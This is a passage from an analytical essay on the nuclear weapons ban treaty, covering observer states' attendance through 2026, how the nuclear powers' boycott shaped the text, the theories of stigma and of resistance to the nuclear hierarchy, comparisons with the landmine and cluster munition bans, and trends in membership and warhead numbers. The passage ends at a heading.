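| Second meeting | 27 November–1 December 2023, New York | 35 | Yes | Yes | No | Australia, Belgium |
| Third meeting | 3–7 March 2025, New York | 31 | No | No | No | Australia |
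| Review conference | 30 November–4 December 2026, New York | UN list to follow | No | No | No | UN list to follow |

The number of observer states hardly changed over the first three meetings, but the number of umbrella states among them fell from five to four and then to one. Sweden and Finland observed in June 2022, a month after applying to join NATO, and neither attended in 2023 or 2025. No nuclear-armed state observed the first three meetings, and none of the nine planned to attend the fourth, according to *Конференция стран—участниц ДЗЯО пройдет без представителей ядерных держав*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

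After the first meeting, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NATO and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* treated the presence of observers from NATO countries as a key sign that the alliance's agreement on nuclear weapons was more complicated than it appeared. That was a fair reading in 2022. The withdrawals since then suggest that these governments were attending to stay in contact with the treaty's members, and were ready to stop when attending became politically more difficult.

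Espen Barth Eide, who had chaired the Oslo conference in 2013, was Norway's foreign minister again. Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*, reports that Eide told parliament in October 2026 that there was value in being present where states discuss disarmament. He said he had sent nobody in 2025 because of heightened threats and the need for NATO unity. On 25 November he said the government had still not decided whether to send a delegation to New York. Norwegian campaigners at the opening five days later saw no Norwegian delegation.

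The German foreign office said that the treaty contradicted Germany's security interests and NATO obligations, and that Russia's war against Ukraine showed nuclear deterrence to be indispensable, Presse Augsburg reported. But the war cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany and Norway attended the Vienna meeting four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and they attended the next meeting too. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 may have mattered as much, because it made American protection look less certain. Harries had called Trump's first election "a gift to the ban movement", expecting American deterrence to seem less attractive under him. In Trump's second term, European governments have mostly responded to their doubts about American protection by trying to strengthen deterrence.

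The meetings were also uncomfortable for allies. In 2022, four months into Russia's war in Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats "irrespective of the circumstances" without singling out Russia. In 2023 they declared that more states than before were under nuclear guarantees or hosting nuclear weapons, and urged hosts to end these arrangements and join the treaty. Belgium and Germany, both hosts, attended that meeting as observers. A NATO government could find it awkward to sit through either declaration, but leaving meant giving up the chance to respond.

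Japan has never attended a meeting of the treaty as an observer. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced on 24 November 2026 that it would not attend the review conference (Asagiri, 2026, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*). The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, had specifically urged Japan to attend because it is the only country to have suffered atomic bombings in war. The Japanese government considers American nuclear deterrence necessary for its security and prefers practical measures that involve both nuclear and non-nuclear states, according to UA.News' *Japan declines observer role at UN nuclear conference*. The government was also considering an emergency exception to its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

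China's absence was harder to reconcile with its long-standing calls to abolish nuclear weapons. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen with Trump and Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping said that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", Asagiri reports, citing ICAN. China could have sent an observer to New York eleven days later without accepting any obligation.

### What the boycott did to the text

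A government that boycotts a negotiation denies it recognition and expertise, and gives up the chance to weaken the text. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty shows all three effects, to different degrees.

The boycott did little extra damage to the treaty's legal authority, since the Netherlands, which attended and voted no, has no more duties under it than France, which stayed away. The absent governments benefited mainly politically, by avoiding any suggestion that a conference that could outvote them was a proper place to decide about their weapons. Their absence also meant that the treaty's supporters could not claim even a failed attempt at compromise with the nuclear powers.

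The loss of expertise is easier to see in the treaty's text. Ford complained in New Paradigms Forum's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* that the drafters declined "to say anything intelligible" about verifying disarmament. That is too harsh, but Article 4 does leave undecided who will inspect and how. Besides the nuclear powers, the negotiations also lacked Norway, which had worked with Britain since 2007 on ways to inspect the dismantling of a warhead without revealing its design. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs, did take part.

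The delegates corrected some errors by themselves. In the draft of 27 June 2017, a state that destroyed its weapons before joining had to let the IAEA check its inventory of nuclear material, but nobody had to verify that its weapons programme was gone. The final text, adopted ten days later, also requires an international authority to verify this. Diplomats could find this kind of gap by reading carefully, without the technical knowledge needed to design inspections.

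The boycott's effect on the treaty's strictness can be estimated from the voting rules. The conference followed the General Assembly's two-thirds rule, which also applied to votes on separate parts of a text. The treaty passed by 122 to 1, with 53 fewer states voting than in the First Committee the previous October. If 53 more states had voted, all against, the treaty would still have passed by 122 to 54, with 69 per cent in favour.

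Individual clauses would have been much less safe. With 54 opponents in the room, a clause put to a separate vote would have failed if just five of the 122 supporters had joined them, because 117 to 59 is just short of two-thirds. The supporters disagreed among themselves about whether to ban threats, and some might well have dropped that clause to get a text that more states could accept. The boycotters probably could not have prevented a treaty by attending, but they could have made it considerably milder.

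The drafting history fits this estimate but cannot prove it. The first draft did not ban threats to use nuclear weapons, but the final treaty does. The ban on stationing also survived, despite strong objections from outside the negotiations. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment commentary warned that this ban would put NATO at an immediate disadvantage, because Russia would not have to change its own deployments. Host countries were best placed to press this objection during the negotiations, but of the five in NATO, only the Netherlands attended.

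The delegates left out explicit bans on transit, planning and financing, even though no nuclear power was there to object. Some delegates had American alliances or busy ports to consider. Others wanted a treaty that umbrella states might one day join, which gave those states some influence on the drafting even though they did not attend.

### Disarmament and security conditions

The nuclear powers' main argument against the ban is that a government that keeps nuclear weapons because it fears an enemy will not give them up while the fear remains, even if other states declare them illegal. When the General Assembly created the working group in 2015, the five nuclear-weapon states objected that its supporters wanted disarmament while ignoring security. According to UNIDIR, they believed that only an approach based on consensus and grounded in the international security situation could include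 everyone.

Harries argues that Russia and China arm themselves mainly because of American conventional military strength (the aircraft, ships and precise missiles that could defeat them without nuclear weapons). A ban would not reduce that strength. It also depends on public pressure, which can influence the American, British and French governments but has little effect on those of Russia and China. He concludes that the ban, if it worked at all, would weaken the democracies and their allies and benefit Russia and China.

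The first part of this argument is sound. The treaty contains no limits on conventional forces and no way to settle the disputes that make governments want a deterrent. Two rivals ready to disarm would have to negotiate those matters elsewhere. The second part is less certain, because NATO's members have so far resisted the pressure and no ally has lost its nuclear protection.

The treaty's members reply that nuclear weapons cause much of the insecurity. Their 2022 declaration described the weapons as instruments of coercion that heighten tensions. If they are right, states that wait for better relations before disarming could wait for ever, because the arsenals keep relations bad. History offers some support to each side. The United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts only after their relations improved in the late 1980s, but negotiating those cuts also helped to build trust.

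The nuclear powers have also been vague about which conditions would be enough. In 2018 the United States began an initiative, later called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, to discuss this with other governments, and around 40 countries attended its first full meeting in 2019. The initiative is evidence that Washington meant the argument seriously, but the participants never agreed on a list of conditions that would oblige a nuclear power to begin disarming. States without the weapons therefore still could not tell what would have to change or how they could help.

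## How a ban without the nuclear powers is supposed to work

The ban treaty's supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to sign it. According to *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018), for many supporters the refusal was "precisely the point", because they wanted the treaty to put their own rejection of the existing order into law. Without the nuclear powers' signatures, the treaty can change what those states do only by means other than legal obligation. One group of writers expects it to work through shame. Another thinks it has already changed who may speak about nuclear weapons, whatever happens to the warheads. Sceptics expect it to do little except harm the NPT and Western alliances.

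### From shame to policy

According to an article on the academic site E-International Relations, ICAN argued that the treaty's strength would lie in its norms rather than in surveillance or force. A norm is a shared expectation about proper behaviour, and a stigma is the disgrace attached to breaking one. Beatrice Fihn, ICAN's director at the time, wrote in a blog post that a ban would "codify the stigma" against causing inhumane suffering. She also wrote in the journal *Survival* in 2017 that stigma can make a weapon "incompatible with the identity a state wishes to hold in the world".

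The political scientists Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, worked this out in more detail. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. The humanitarian conferences and the treaty turn nuclear weapons from a mark of prestige into a mark of disgrace.
2. Leaders or citizens in the nuclear-armed states and their allies come to accept that judgement.
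3. Leaders change their own minds, or else voters, parliaments and banks put pressure on them.
4. Governments change policy, for example by sending home an ally's weapons or deciding not to replace their own.

The second step is the hardest. Sauer and Reveraert use the sociologist Erving Goffman's definition of stigma, "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". Stigma works only on people who share the beliefs of those condemning them, and many leaders of nuclear powers are proud of their nuclear weapons. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote in 2015 that without them Britain would become "a kind of military capon". Sauer and Reveraert accept that there is no stigma while governments think like this. They see a beginning in 2010, when the nuclear powers joined in expressing concern about the weapons' humanitarian consequences. But *Towards the Prohibition of Nuclear Arms* (2017), published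 by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, points out that the weapons deter because of those same consequences.

It is also normally the powerful who stigmatize the weak, but here weaker states are trying to shame the nuclear powers. Sauer and Reveraert answer with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that power is a group's ability to act together, an ability that states without nuclear weapons had rarely used before 2010. This explains well how those states won votes in the General Assembly, but it is less clear why a government that does not need their approval would feel ashamed.

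Their best example of leaders changing their minds is South Africa's decision to disarm. According to Desmond Tutu, President F. W. de Klerk called this an essential part of the country's move from "a pariah state" to an accepted member of the family of nations. But South Africa was a pariah mainly because of apartheid, and its government did not admit to having built the bombs until 1993, after it had destroyed them. The war in Angola, which had helped to justify the bombs, was also over. The case shows that a government may give up nuclear weapons to improve its reputation, but South Africa did so while also changing its whole political system and facing a smaller military threat.

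Sauer and Reveraert look to democracies for pressure from below. They thought Britain was the nuclear power most likely to give way in the medium term, because the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, had said he would never use nuclear weapons, the Scottish National Party opposed them and money for defence was short. If the theory is right, British politicians should find the weapons harder to defend as the treaty gains members. The early evidence is against it, since Labour under Corbyn's successor won the 2024 election promising to keep and renew them. Seven years may be too short for a norm to spread, but a theory with no timetable is very hard to refute. A fairer test is whether opinion and money turn against the weapons before policy does, and do so first in the countries where campaigners are most active. If they move the other way in those countries for many years, the theory is probably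 wrong.

### How governments deflect shame

Sauer and Reveraert also describe four ways in which a government can escape a stigma. It can avoid the subject, as Israel does by neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons, or as the nuclear powers did by staying away from the negotiations. It can reject the stigma outright, as the United States, Britain and France did on the day the treaty was adopted. It can claim that the weapons serve a higher purpose, such as peace between the great powers. Or it can blame other countries, as India blames China and Pakistan for its need for a deterrent, and Pakistan blames India.

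Shaming can also backfire. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, other European governments imposed diplomatic sanctions. Many Austrians saw this as an attack on a fair election, and Sauer and Reveraert report that support for the European Union fell and nationalist feeling grew. They think shaming might similarly make nuclear-armed states more determined to keep their weapons.

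Avoidance is only weak evidence that stigma already works. Governments seldom hide what they are proud of, but Israel has other reasons for silence, including the risk of provoking its neighbours into building their own bombs. All four responses also predate the treaty, so their use today is little evidence of its effect. Stronger evidence would be a parliament no longer accepting one of these responses from a government that had relied on it.

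### Banks and pension funds

Finance is the easiest part of the theory to observe. Customers ask a bank or pension fund to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, the bank or fund sells its shares or refuses loans, and the companies find the work less attractive. Chwieroth, a scholar of international finance whom Sauer and Reveraert quote, thinks stigma is especially strong in finance because the industry depends on confidence and credibility.

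Their figures come from PAX, which keeps lists of investors. Between 2014 and 2016, the number of institutions that fully excluded nuclear weapons companies rose from 8 to 18, while the number PAX listed as doing too little fell about 5 per cent, from 411 to 390. These changes came before the treaty existed, so they can only be credited to the wider campaign. Norway's state pension fund excluded companies such as Lockheed Martin and Safran, although Norway relies on American nuclear weapons. In 2018 the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, decided to sell its holdings. The Belgian bank KBC did the same and explicitly referred to the treaty, so its decision is the best single piece of evidence that the text itself had an effect. Belgium had not joined the treaty, so the bank had no legal duty to act.

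The weakest part of the case for divestment is the claim that banks can hinder weapons production. Companies that build submarines and missiles depend on government contracts, and when one fund sells their shares, another investor buys them. Divestment would have to spread widely before it made a warhead noticeably more expensive. The example of the American company Textron is a reason not to expect too much from investors. Campaigners had pressed its shareholders for years before it stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, but the company attributed the decision to falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. Textron had lost its buyers, whereas each maker of nuclear weapons has one main buyer, the government the campaign is trying to persuade.

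### A change in who may speak

Ritchie and Egeland expect something different from the treaty. They see the humanitarian initiative as resistance to a hierarchy in which a few states decide about nuclear weapons and the rest live with the decision. They borrow a division of power into four kinds from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall:

- **Compulsory power** is direct control by force or threat, as when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 on the claim that it had forbidden weapons.
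- **Institutional power** works through rules, such as the NPT's recognition of five nuclear-weapon states.
- **Structural power** comes from a state's position, such as a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.
- **Productive power** shapes what people regard as common sense, for instance the belief that nuclear weapons are safe in the hands of "responsible" countries and dangerous only elsewhere.

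States without nuclear weapons have little compulsory or structural power, but they can challenge the common sense that supports the nuclear hierarchy and then use their majority at the UN to write the new view into a treaty. A nuclear power that claims a special right to its weapons then has to defend that claim against a written rule. The South African international relations scholar Pretorius (2017) argues that this challenge is justified because the harm from nuclear weapons would cross borders.

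Egel and Ward (2022), in *Hierarchy, revisionism, and subordinate actors*, argue that weak states usually cannot improve their own rank but can undermine the ideas that justify the ranking. They tend to do so when ordinary reform has failed and when they have allies and arguments from earlier campaigns. Both conditions held by 2016, after two decades of deadlock in Geneva and successful campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Sascha Hach, in *Rule & Resistance in the Nuclear Order*, adds that anti-colonialism was part of the motive. Egel and Ward think the treaty is unlikely to directly persuade nuclear powers to disarm, though it could have unpredictable effects on other hierarchies.

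On this account the treaty succeeded in part as soon as it was adopted. *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* calls it "an act of self-empowerment" for its supporters, and Kjølv Egeland argues that it "transforms the nature of the global nuclear hierarchy". Some diplomats felt this change. In 2016 Shorna-Kay Richards of Jamaica told an audience in Mexico City that the initiative had proved that states without nuclear weapons have a say: "Our voice matters. We have agency."

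Much of the evidence for this consists of statements by people who wanted the campaign to succeed. Ritchie and Egeland recognise this difficulty, noting that when Fihn called the initiative an uprising, she was trying to bring one about as well as describe it. The international relations scholar Laura Considine argues that taking legitimacy away from nuclear possession would require a stronger attack on existing ideas and institutions than the treaty's supporters have been willing to make. The preamble's praise for the NPT, which gives the five powers their special status, supports her argument.

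Wunderlich (2026) acknowledges in *Challenging hierarchies in the nuclear order* that, five years after the treaty took effect, no warhead had demonstrably been dismantled because of it. This doesn't count against the resistance account, which doesn't predict disarmament. But if the treaty's existence alone confirms the account, nothing could count against it. The account should at least predict that states without nuclear weapons will go on to win decisions that the nuclear powers oppose. One such decision created the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, against the votes of Britain, France and Russia. If there were few others, or if the treaty's members stopped attending its meetings and returned to the old forums on the old terms, the hierarchy would have survived. A state that speaks more freely may still have no influence over any warhead, so its gain in standing would be real but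 limited.

### The sceptics' account

Sceptics such as De Champchesnel (2021), in *The TPNW enters into force*, point out that all the treaty's members had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore legally obliges no state to give up warheads, and any wider effect depends on public pressure, which Harries expected to weaken the democracies and their allies rather than Russia and China. The quarrel over the treaty also makes it harder for the NPT's members to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons.

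The first claim is nearly right, because no nuclear power has lost a base due to the treaty's extra duties, such as the ban on hosting nuclear weapons.

The claim that the ban has damaged the NPT is weaker, because it may confuse cause and effect. *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* treats the ban as a product of long disputes within the NPT, and the European Leadership Network's *Why the NPT and TPNW must work together to prevent nuclear insecurity* says many states lost patience because the NPT's disarmament promises were not carried out. The timing supports this view. The 2015 review conference failed over the Middle East before anyone had begun negotiating a ban, and at the 2022 conference Russia blocked agreement over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its forces had occupied. The ban has probably added some bitterness. To show that it did serious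 damage, sceptics would need a case in which governments failed to agree because of the ban, or in which a country used it as an excuse to weaken its promises under the NPT.

The claim about democracies is surely true of pressure from voters, but governments also put pressure on one another. In November 2022, after months of Russian nuclear threats, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia belongs to the group and did not block the wording. Nobody has shown that the treaty caused this, and China and India have their own reasons to fear nuclear war. But the declaration suggests that an autocracy may care what its trading partners think, even if it can ignore its own citizens. The sceptics would be wrong on this point if Russia or China accepted a limit on its nuclear forces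 and gave pressure from other governments as a reason.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The supporters' main historical argument, which the Mexican chair made in Nayarit, is that weapons are eliminated after they are prohibited. Ray Acheson, a leading campaigner, repeated it in Carnegie Council's *Banning Nuclear Weapons with 2017 Nobel Peace Prize Winner ICAN* (2017), citing biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster bombs.

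Biological and chemical weapons do not fit the argument well, because the superpowers took part in negotiating both treaties from the start. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them, and the Soviet Union joined that treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Both countries helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, after agreeing in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical stocks.

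The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are much closer precedents for the nuclear ban, because campaigners and medium-sized states led both and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaties. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or near it. A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until a farmer or child finds them. UNIDIR's *Viewing Nuclear Weapons Through a Humanitarian Lens* (2023) calls comparisons between these campaigns and the nuclear one "somewhat controversial".

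| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | December 1997 | December 2008 | September 2017 |
| Signed at the opening | 122 states | 94 states | About 50 states |
| States that had held the weapon | About 130 | About 90 | 9 today, plus South Africa and three former Soviet republics |
| Current holders among the first signatories | Many, including Britain, France and Germany | Many, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan | None |
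| Military value | Modest; other weapons can do much of the work | Greater, but partly replaceable | Very high in the view of the owners; no accepted replacement |
| Conduct of major states outside | The United States mostly stopped using them; Russia did not | The United States used them less, then supplied them to Ukraine; Russia kept using them | No comparable restraint on possession |

The military value of mines was already in doubt when the campaign began. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, which found that anti-personnel mines had rarely made much difference to the result. The same year, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. It is much easier for a minister to give up a weapon when generals say this about it. Cluster munitions were harder to give up,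 so the negotiators made concessions. They exempted some advanced weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, and they allowed members to fight alongside allies that still used the banned ones. The mine treaty likewise did not ban anti-vehicle mines. Members could therefore keep an alliance with Washington and some other means of stopping an army.

Petrova (2018) finds that campaign groups also moved questions about the use of force out of closed meetings of commanders and arms-control diplomats and into public debate. The nuclear campaign copied this, with some success.

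Both treaties achieved a lot among their members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and, by the end of 2023, had destroyed all the cluster munitions they had declared. Among non-members, the mine treaty's influence is clearest in the United States, which left the negotiations in 1997 when other governments refused an exception for Korea. Yet apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, it has not used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and it has made none since 1997. The treaty does not explain all of this restraint, because Congress had already stopped exports in 1992. The policy also proved easy to reverse. President Obama limited use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine in 2024, a year after sending it cluster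 munitions.

Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Follow up initiatives and challenges*, a European teaching unit, observes that these norms emerged after the Cold War, in a relatively secure world dominated by the United States, and did much to restrain American conduct. Those conditions favoured such a campaign, but the nuclear ban treaty arrived after Russia had annexed Crimea and as China was beginning to enlarge its arsenal.

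### Withdrawals by Russia's neighbours

Lithuania was the first state to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty. Five countries then left the mine treaty.

| State | Treaty | Vote in parliament | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 18 July 2024 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Latvia | Mines | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
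| Lithuania | Mines | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | Mines | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defended their countries. The Finnish government gave a similar reason on 1 April, saying it wanted more ways to prepare for a changed security situation. Lithuania had already argued that Russia used cluster munitions and that a defender should not rule out an effective weapon in advance.

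Ukraine could not leave in this way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

Put simply, a government gives up a weapon when the damage to its reputation, the legal problems and the expense of keeping it outweigh the security it adds beyond the best alternative. Before 2022, mines added little security for most European states, so even a modest stigma was enough to make them give mines up. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours, and by acting together those neighbours limited the damage to each one's reputation. They seem to have faced little opposition at home, since Finland's parliament voted for withdrawal by 157 to 18 and Poland's lower house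 by 413 to 15.

About 160 states remain in the mine treaty, and those that left gave notice, waited the required six months and promised to keep obeying the law of war. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay. Its foreign minister, Eide, warned that withdrawals weaken the stigma and make it easier for others to use mines. States that did not feel directly threatened kept to the norm, as did Norway, but most governments that thought they might soon need mines abandoned it. Finland and Poland had long hesitated to join for the same reason, and did so only in 2012.

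### How far the precedent reaches

Like mines and cluster munitions, nuclear weapons harm civilians indiscriminately, cause some harm that lasts for decades, and leave survivors who can speak for a campaign to ban them. Doctors, the Red Cross and diplomats from medium-sized states, often the same individuals, worked together on all three campaigns. Supporters of each ban accepted a treaty without the great powers because they thought a strong rule would be more useful than a weak one that everybody might sign.

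The differences matter more for the outcome. Many states that owned mines and cluster munitions were among the first to sign the treaties banning them, so members destroyed weapons from the start, and each one that did so helped show the others that it was safe. No nuclear power has done this under the ban treaty. Only nine governments need persuading, but each watches its rivals closely and none wants to disarm first. Most think that nuclear weapons protect the state's survival and that no other weapon does the same. A norm against nuclear use has one advantage in that it can build on the restraint shown since 1945, whereas armies routinely used mines and cluster munitions before the bans.

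The withdrawals also show why the ban treaty's long list of members is weak evidence of how its norm would hold up under threat. None of those members gave up nuclear weapons or an ally's nuclear protection to join, so their commitment has not been tested as Finland's was. All five countries that left the mine treaty rely on American nuclear weapons. If fear of Russia led them to take back a weapon of modest value, shame alone is very unlikely to make them give up the one they value most while that fear lasts.

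### What each account predicts

All three accounts predict that the treaty will not shrink arsenals quickly. Their predictions differ more on allies, money and opinion. The stigma account predicts change in these areas within years, while the sceptics expect little change, or change only in the West.

| | Stigmatisation | Resistance to hierarchy | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenals | Cuts in the long run, first in a democracy such as Britain | No particular change needed | No cuts because of the treaty; if any come, only in democracies |
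| Allies | Some stop hosting weapons, attend as observers and eventually join | They may stay out, but other states defer to them and their protectors less | They stay out; if pressure works, NATO divides |
| Finance | Banks and funds drop the makers of nuclear weapons in growing numbers | No clear prediction | Some Western funds sell, but government contracts keep the work going |
| Public opinion | Turns against the country's own weapons, before policy changes | People in states without the weapons come to expect a say | Changes little, or matters only in democracies |

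## Arsenals, memberships and money since the treaty

In the nine years since governments adopted the ban treaty, its membership and the number of usable warheads have both grown. Neither increase is good evidence of the treaty's effect, because the states that joined had no nuclear weapons and the states that built more warheads did so for other reasons. The behaviour of allies, host countries and investors is better evidence, though it is harder to measure.

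### Parties and signatories

The treaty had 75 parties when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, combined the two groups into a total of 101 countries, according to Bích Hồng's Vietnamese news report *Chủ tịch Hội nghị TPNW cảnh báo rủi ro*. That is just over half of the 197 states that could join, but the treaty's prohibitions bind only the parties. Brazil signed the day the treaty opened for signature, in September 2017, and had still not ratified it at the end of 2025.

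Membership growth has slowed considerably. The treaty had 68 parties at the end of 2022 and gained only seven more in the next four years. In 2025 only Ghana ratified it and only Kyrgyzstan signed it.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor compares this pace with that of earlier treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The ban treaty fell behind all of them about three and a half years after it opened for signature. Its pace picked up after the COVID-19 pandemic, and it has since followed roughly the same path as the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention at the same age. The comparison slightly overstates the ban treaty's progress, because the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to both of those treaties from the start. The UN also had only about 150 members in the late 1970s, so the same number of parties was a larger share of the world's states.

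The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are closer comparisons, and both grew faster. Nine years after opening for signature, the mine treaty had about 150 parties and the cluster munitions treaty about 100, although both required many of their members to destroy weapons. The ban treaty requires much less of most states. By the Monitor's count, 53 states outside it could join without changing any policy. Some probably don't want to quarrel with the United States, and for others ratification is a low priority.

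Five older regional treaties ban nuclear weapons from Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. At the end of 2025, 60 of the ban treaty's 74 parties belonged to one of these zones, so they had already given up the right to nuclear weapons twice, once under the NPT and once under a regional treaty.

The Monitor found that every party and signatory complied with the prohibitions in 2025, as expected of countries that had so little to change. In 2024 Kazakhstan had let Russia use a firing range on its territory as the target area for an intercontinental missile test, which the Monitor judged to be a breach of the ban on assistance. No such test seems to have taken place there in 2025, so the Monitor now rates Kazakhstan as compliant. If Kazakhstan refused Russia a second test because of the treaty, the treaty would have changed the behaviour of a nuclear power's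 ally. But Russia's missile programme was in trouble that year, and Russia may not have asked.

The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution each year urging states to join the treaty, and the votes give a broader measure of sympathy. The Monitor counts 140 states as supporters, including 41 that have voted for the treaty without signing it, and 44 as opponents. The number of undecided states fell from 17 in 2023 to 13 in 2025. All nine nuclear-armed states vote against the resolution, including China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not opposed the talks in 2016.

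### Warheads available for use

The FAS analysts who supply the Monitor's figures distinguish usable warheads from retired ones waiting to be dismantled. Usable warheads are either deployed on missiles and at bomber bases or held in reserve. Their number reached a low in 2017 and has risen in each of the nine years since. The table's figures for 2022 to 2024 are estimates the same analysts published at the time.

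| Start of year | Warheads available for use | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9,272 | – |
| 2022 | 9,440 | +168 over five years |
| 2023 | 9,576 | +136 |
| 2024 | 9,585 | +9 |
| 2025 | 9,604 | +19 |
| 2026 | 9,745 | +141 |

The total number of warheads, including retired ones, fell from 12,331 to 12,187 during 2025, because Russia and the United States are still dismantling weapons they retired earlier, which more than offset the new ones. Governments can therefore truthfully claim that the world has fewer nuclear weapons each year, even though the number of usable ones is rising. The usable number, which campaigners can cite just as truthfully, is more relevant to the danger of war. The total may soon stop falling, because only 2,442 retired warheads remained at the start of 2026, about 285 fewer than a year earlier.

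China accounts for most of the increase. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had about 270 warheads in January 2017 and at least 600 in January 2025. This increase of roughly 330 about equals the net growth of all nine arsenals over the same period. Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea also expanded their arsenals in 2025. France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads for the first time in decades, and the United States also plans an expansion, according to Hans Kristensen of FAS, quoted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

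All these figures are estimates, since governments publish little about their arsenals and have recently become more secretive.

The number of deployed warheads rose by 108 in 2025, to 4,012. It could rise much faster now because New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The two countries now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. Either could take warheads out of storage and put them on missiles that have room for them, which would make more warheads ready to fire without changing the number available for use.

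The Monitor reports that every nuclear-armed state was developing or producing new warheads or delivery systems in 2025. The American programme, which replaces or upgrades every warhead type and delivery system, could cost up to $2 trillion. Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo in October 2025, and seems to have deployed a new intermediate-range missile in Belarus. ICAN estimates that the nine states together spent $100 billion on their nuclear forces in 2024, almost $10 billion more than in 2023.

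Some of this work is badly behind schedule. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests. Shame could cause such delays by making it harder to recruit engineers or raise money, but the Monitor, whose publishers support the treaty, attributes the Russian delays to inefficiency, poor quality control, sanctions and the demands of the war in Ukraine. Many of the programmes are older than the treaty. The United States began planning its own around 2010, and the British parliament voted to replace its missile submarines in July 2016.

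### Why these counts do not measure an effect

The treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, and the two usual ways of estimating it fail here. One compares states that a treaty reached with similar states that it did not, and the other compares the same states before and after the treaty.

The ban treaty's parties had no nuclear weapons in 2017 and have none now, so their record would be the same whether or not the treaty worked. South Africa's experience proves that disarmament is achievable, as Mabhongo told reporters at the review conference, according to Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership*. But South Africa dismantled its bombs more than 25 years before the treaty existed, and no other country has given up nuclear weapons since 2017.

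A comparison over time has a different problem, because other events explain the changes in arsenals much better than the treaty does. Usable warheads reached their lowest number in the year governments adopted the treaty and then began to rise. The United States and Russia had to complete the cuts required by New START by February 2018, and China was beginning its expansion at around the same time. The collapse of arms control and the war in Ukraine came later. The treaty also addressed all nine nuclear-armed states at once, which leaves none to serve as a comparison.

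Even with a good comparison, outside analysts could not detect a small effect. Suppose the treaty had prevented one in ten of the warheads that governments would otherwise have added. Without the treaty, the stockpile would have grown by about 526 warheads since 2017 instead of 473. The difference of 53 is about half of one per cent of the stockpile, and outside analysts can't count secret arsenals that precisely.

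Rising arsenals don't prove that the treaty has failed, because they might have risen faster without it. But supporters who make this argument have no evidence for it. The increase does count against the more ambitious hope that elimination would follow soon after prohibition.

An effect would be easier to see where the treaty calls for a change that a government or company could plausibly make or refuse. Allies could reduce their part in nuclear planning, host countries could send back the nuclear weapons stationed on their territory, and investors could sell their shares in companies that make them. A nuclear power could narrow the circumstances in which it threatens to use its weapons, even if it kept all of them.

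### Allies, hosts and doctrine

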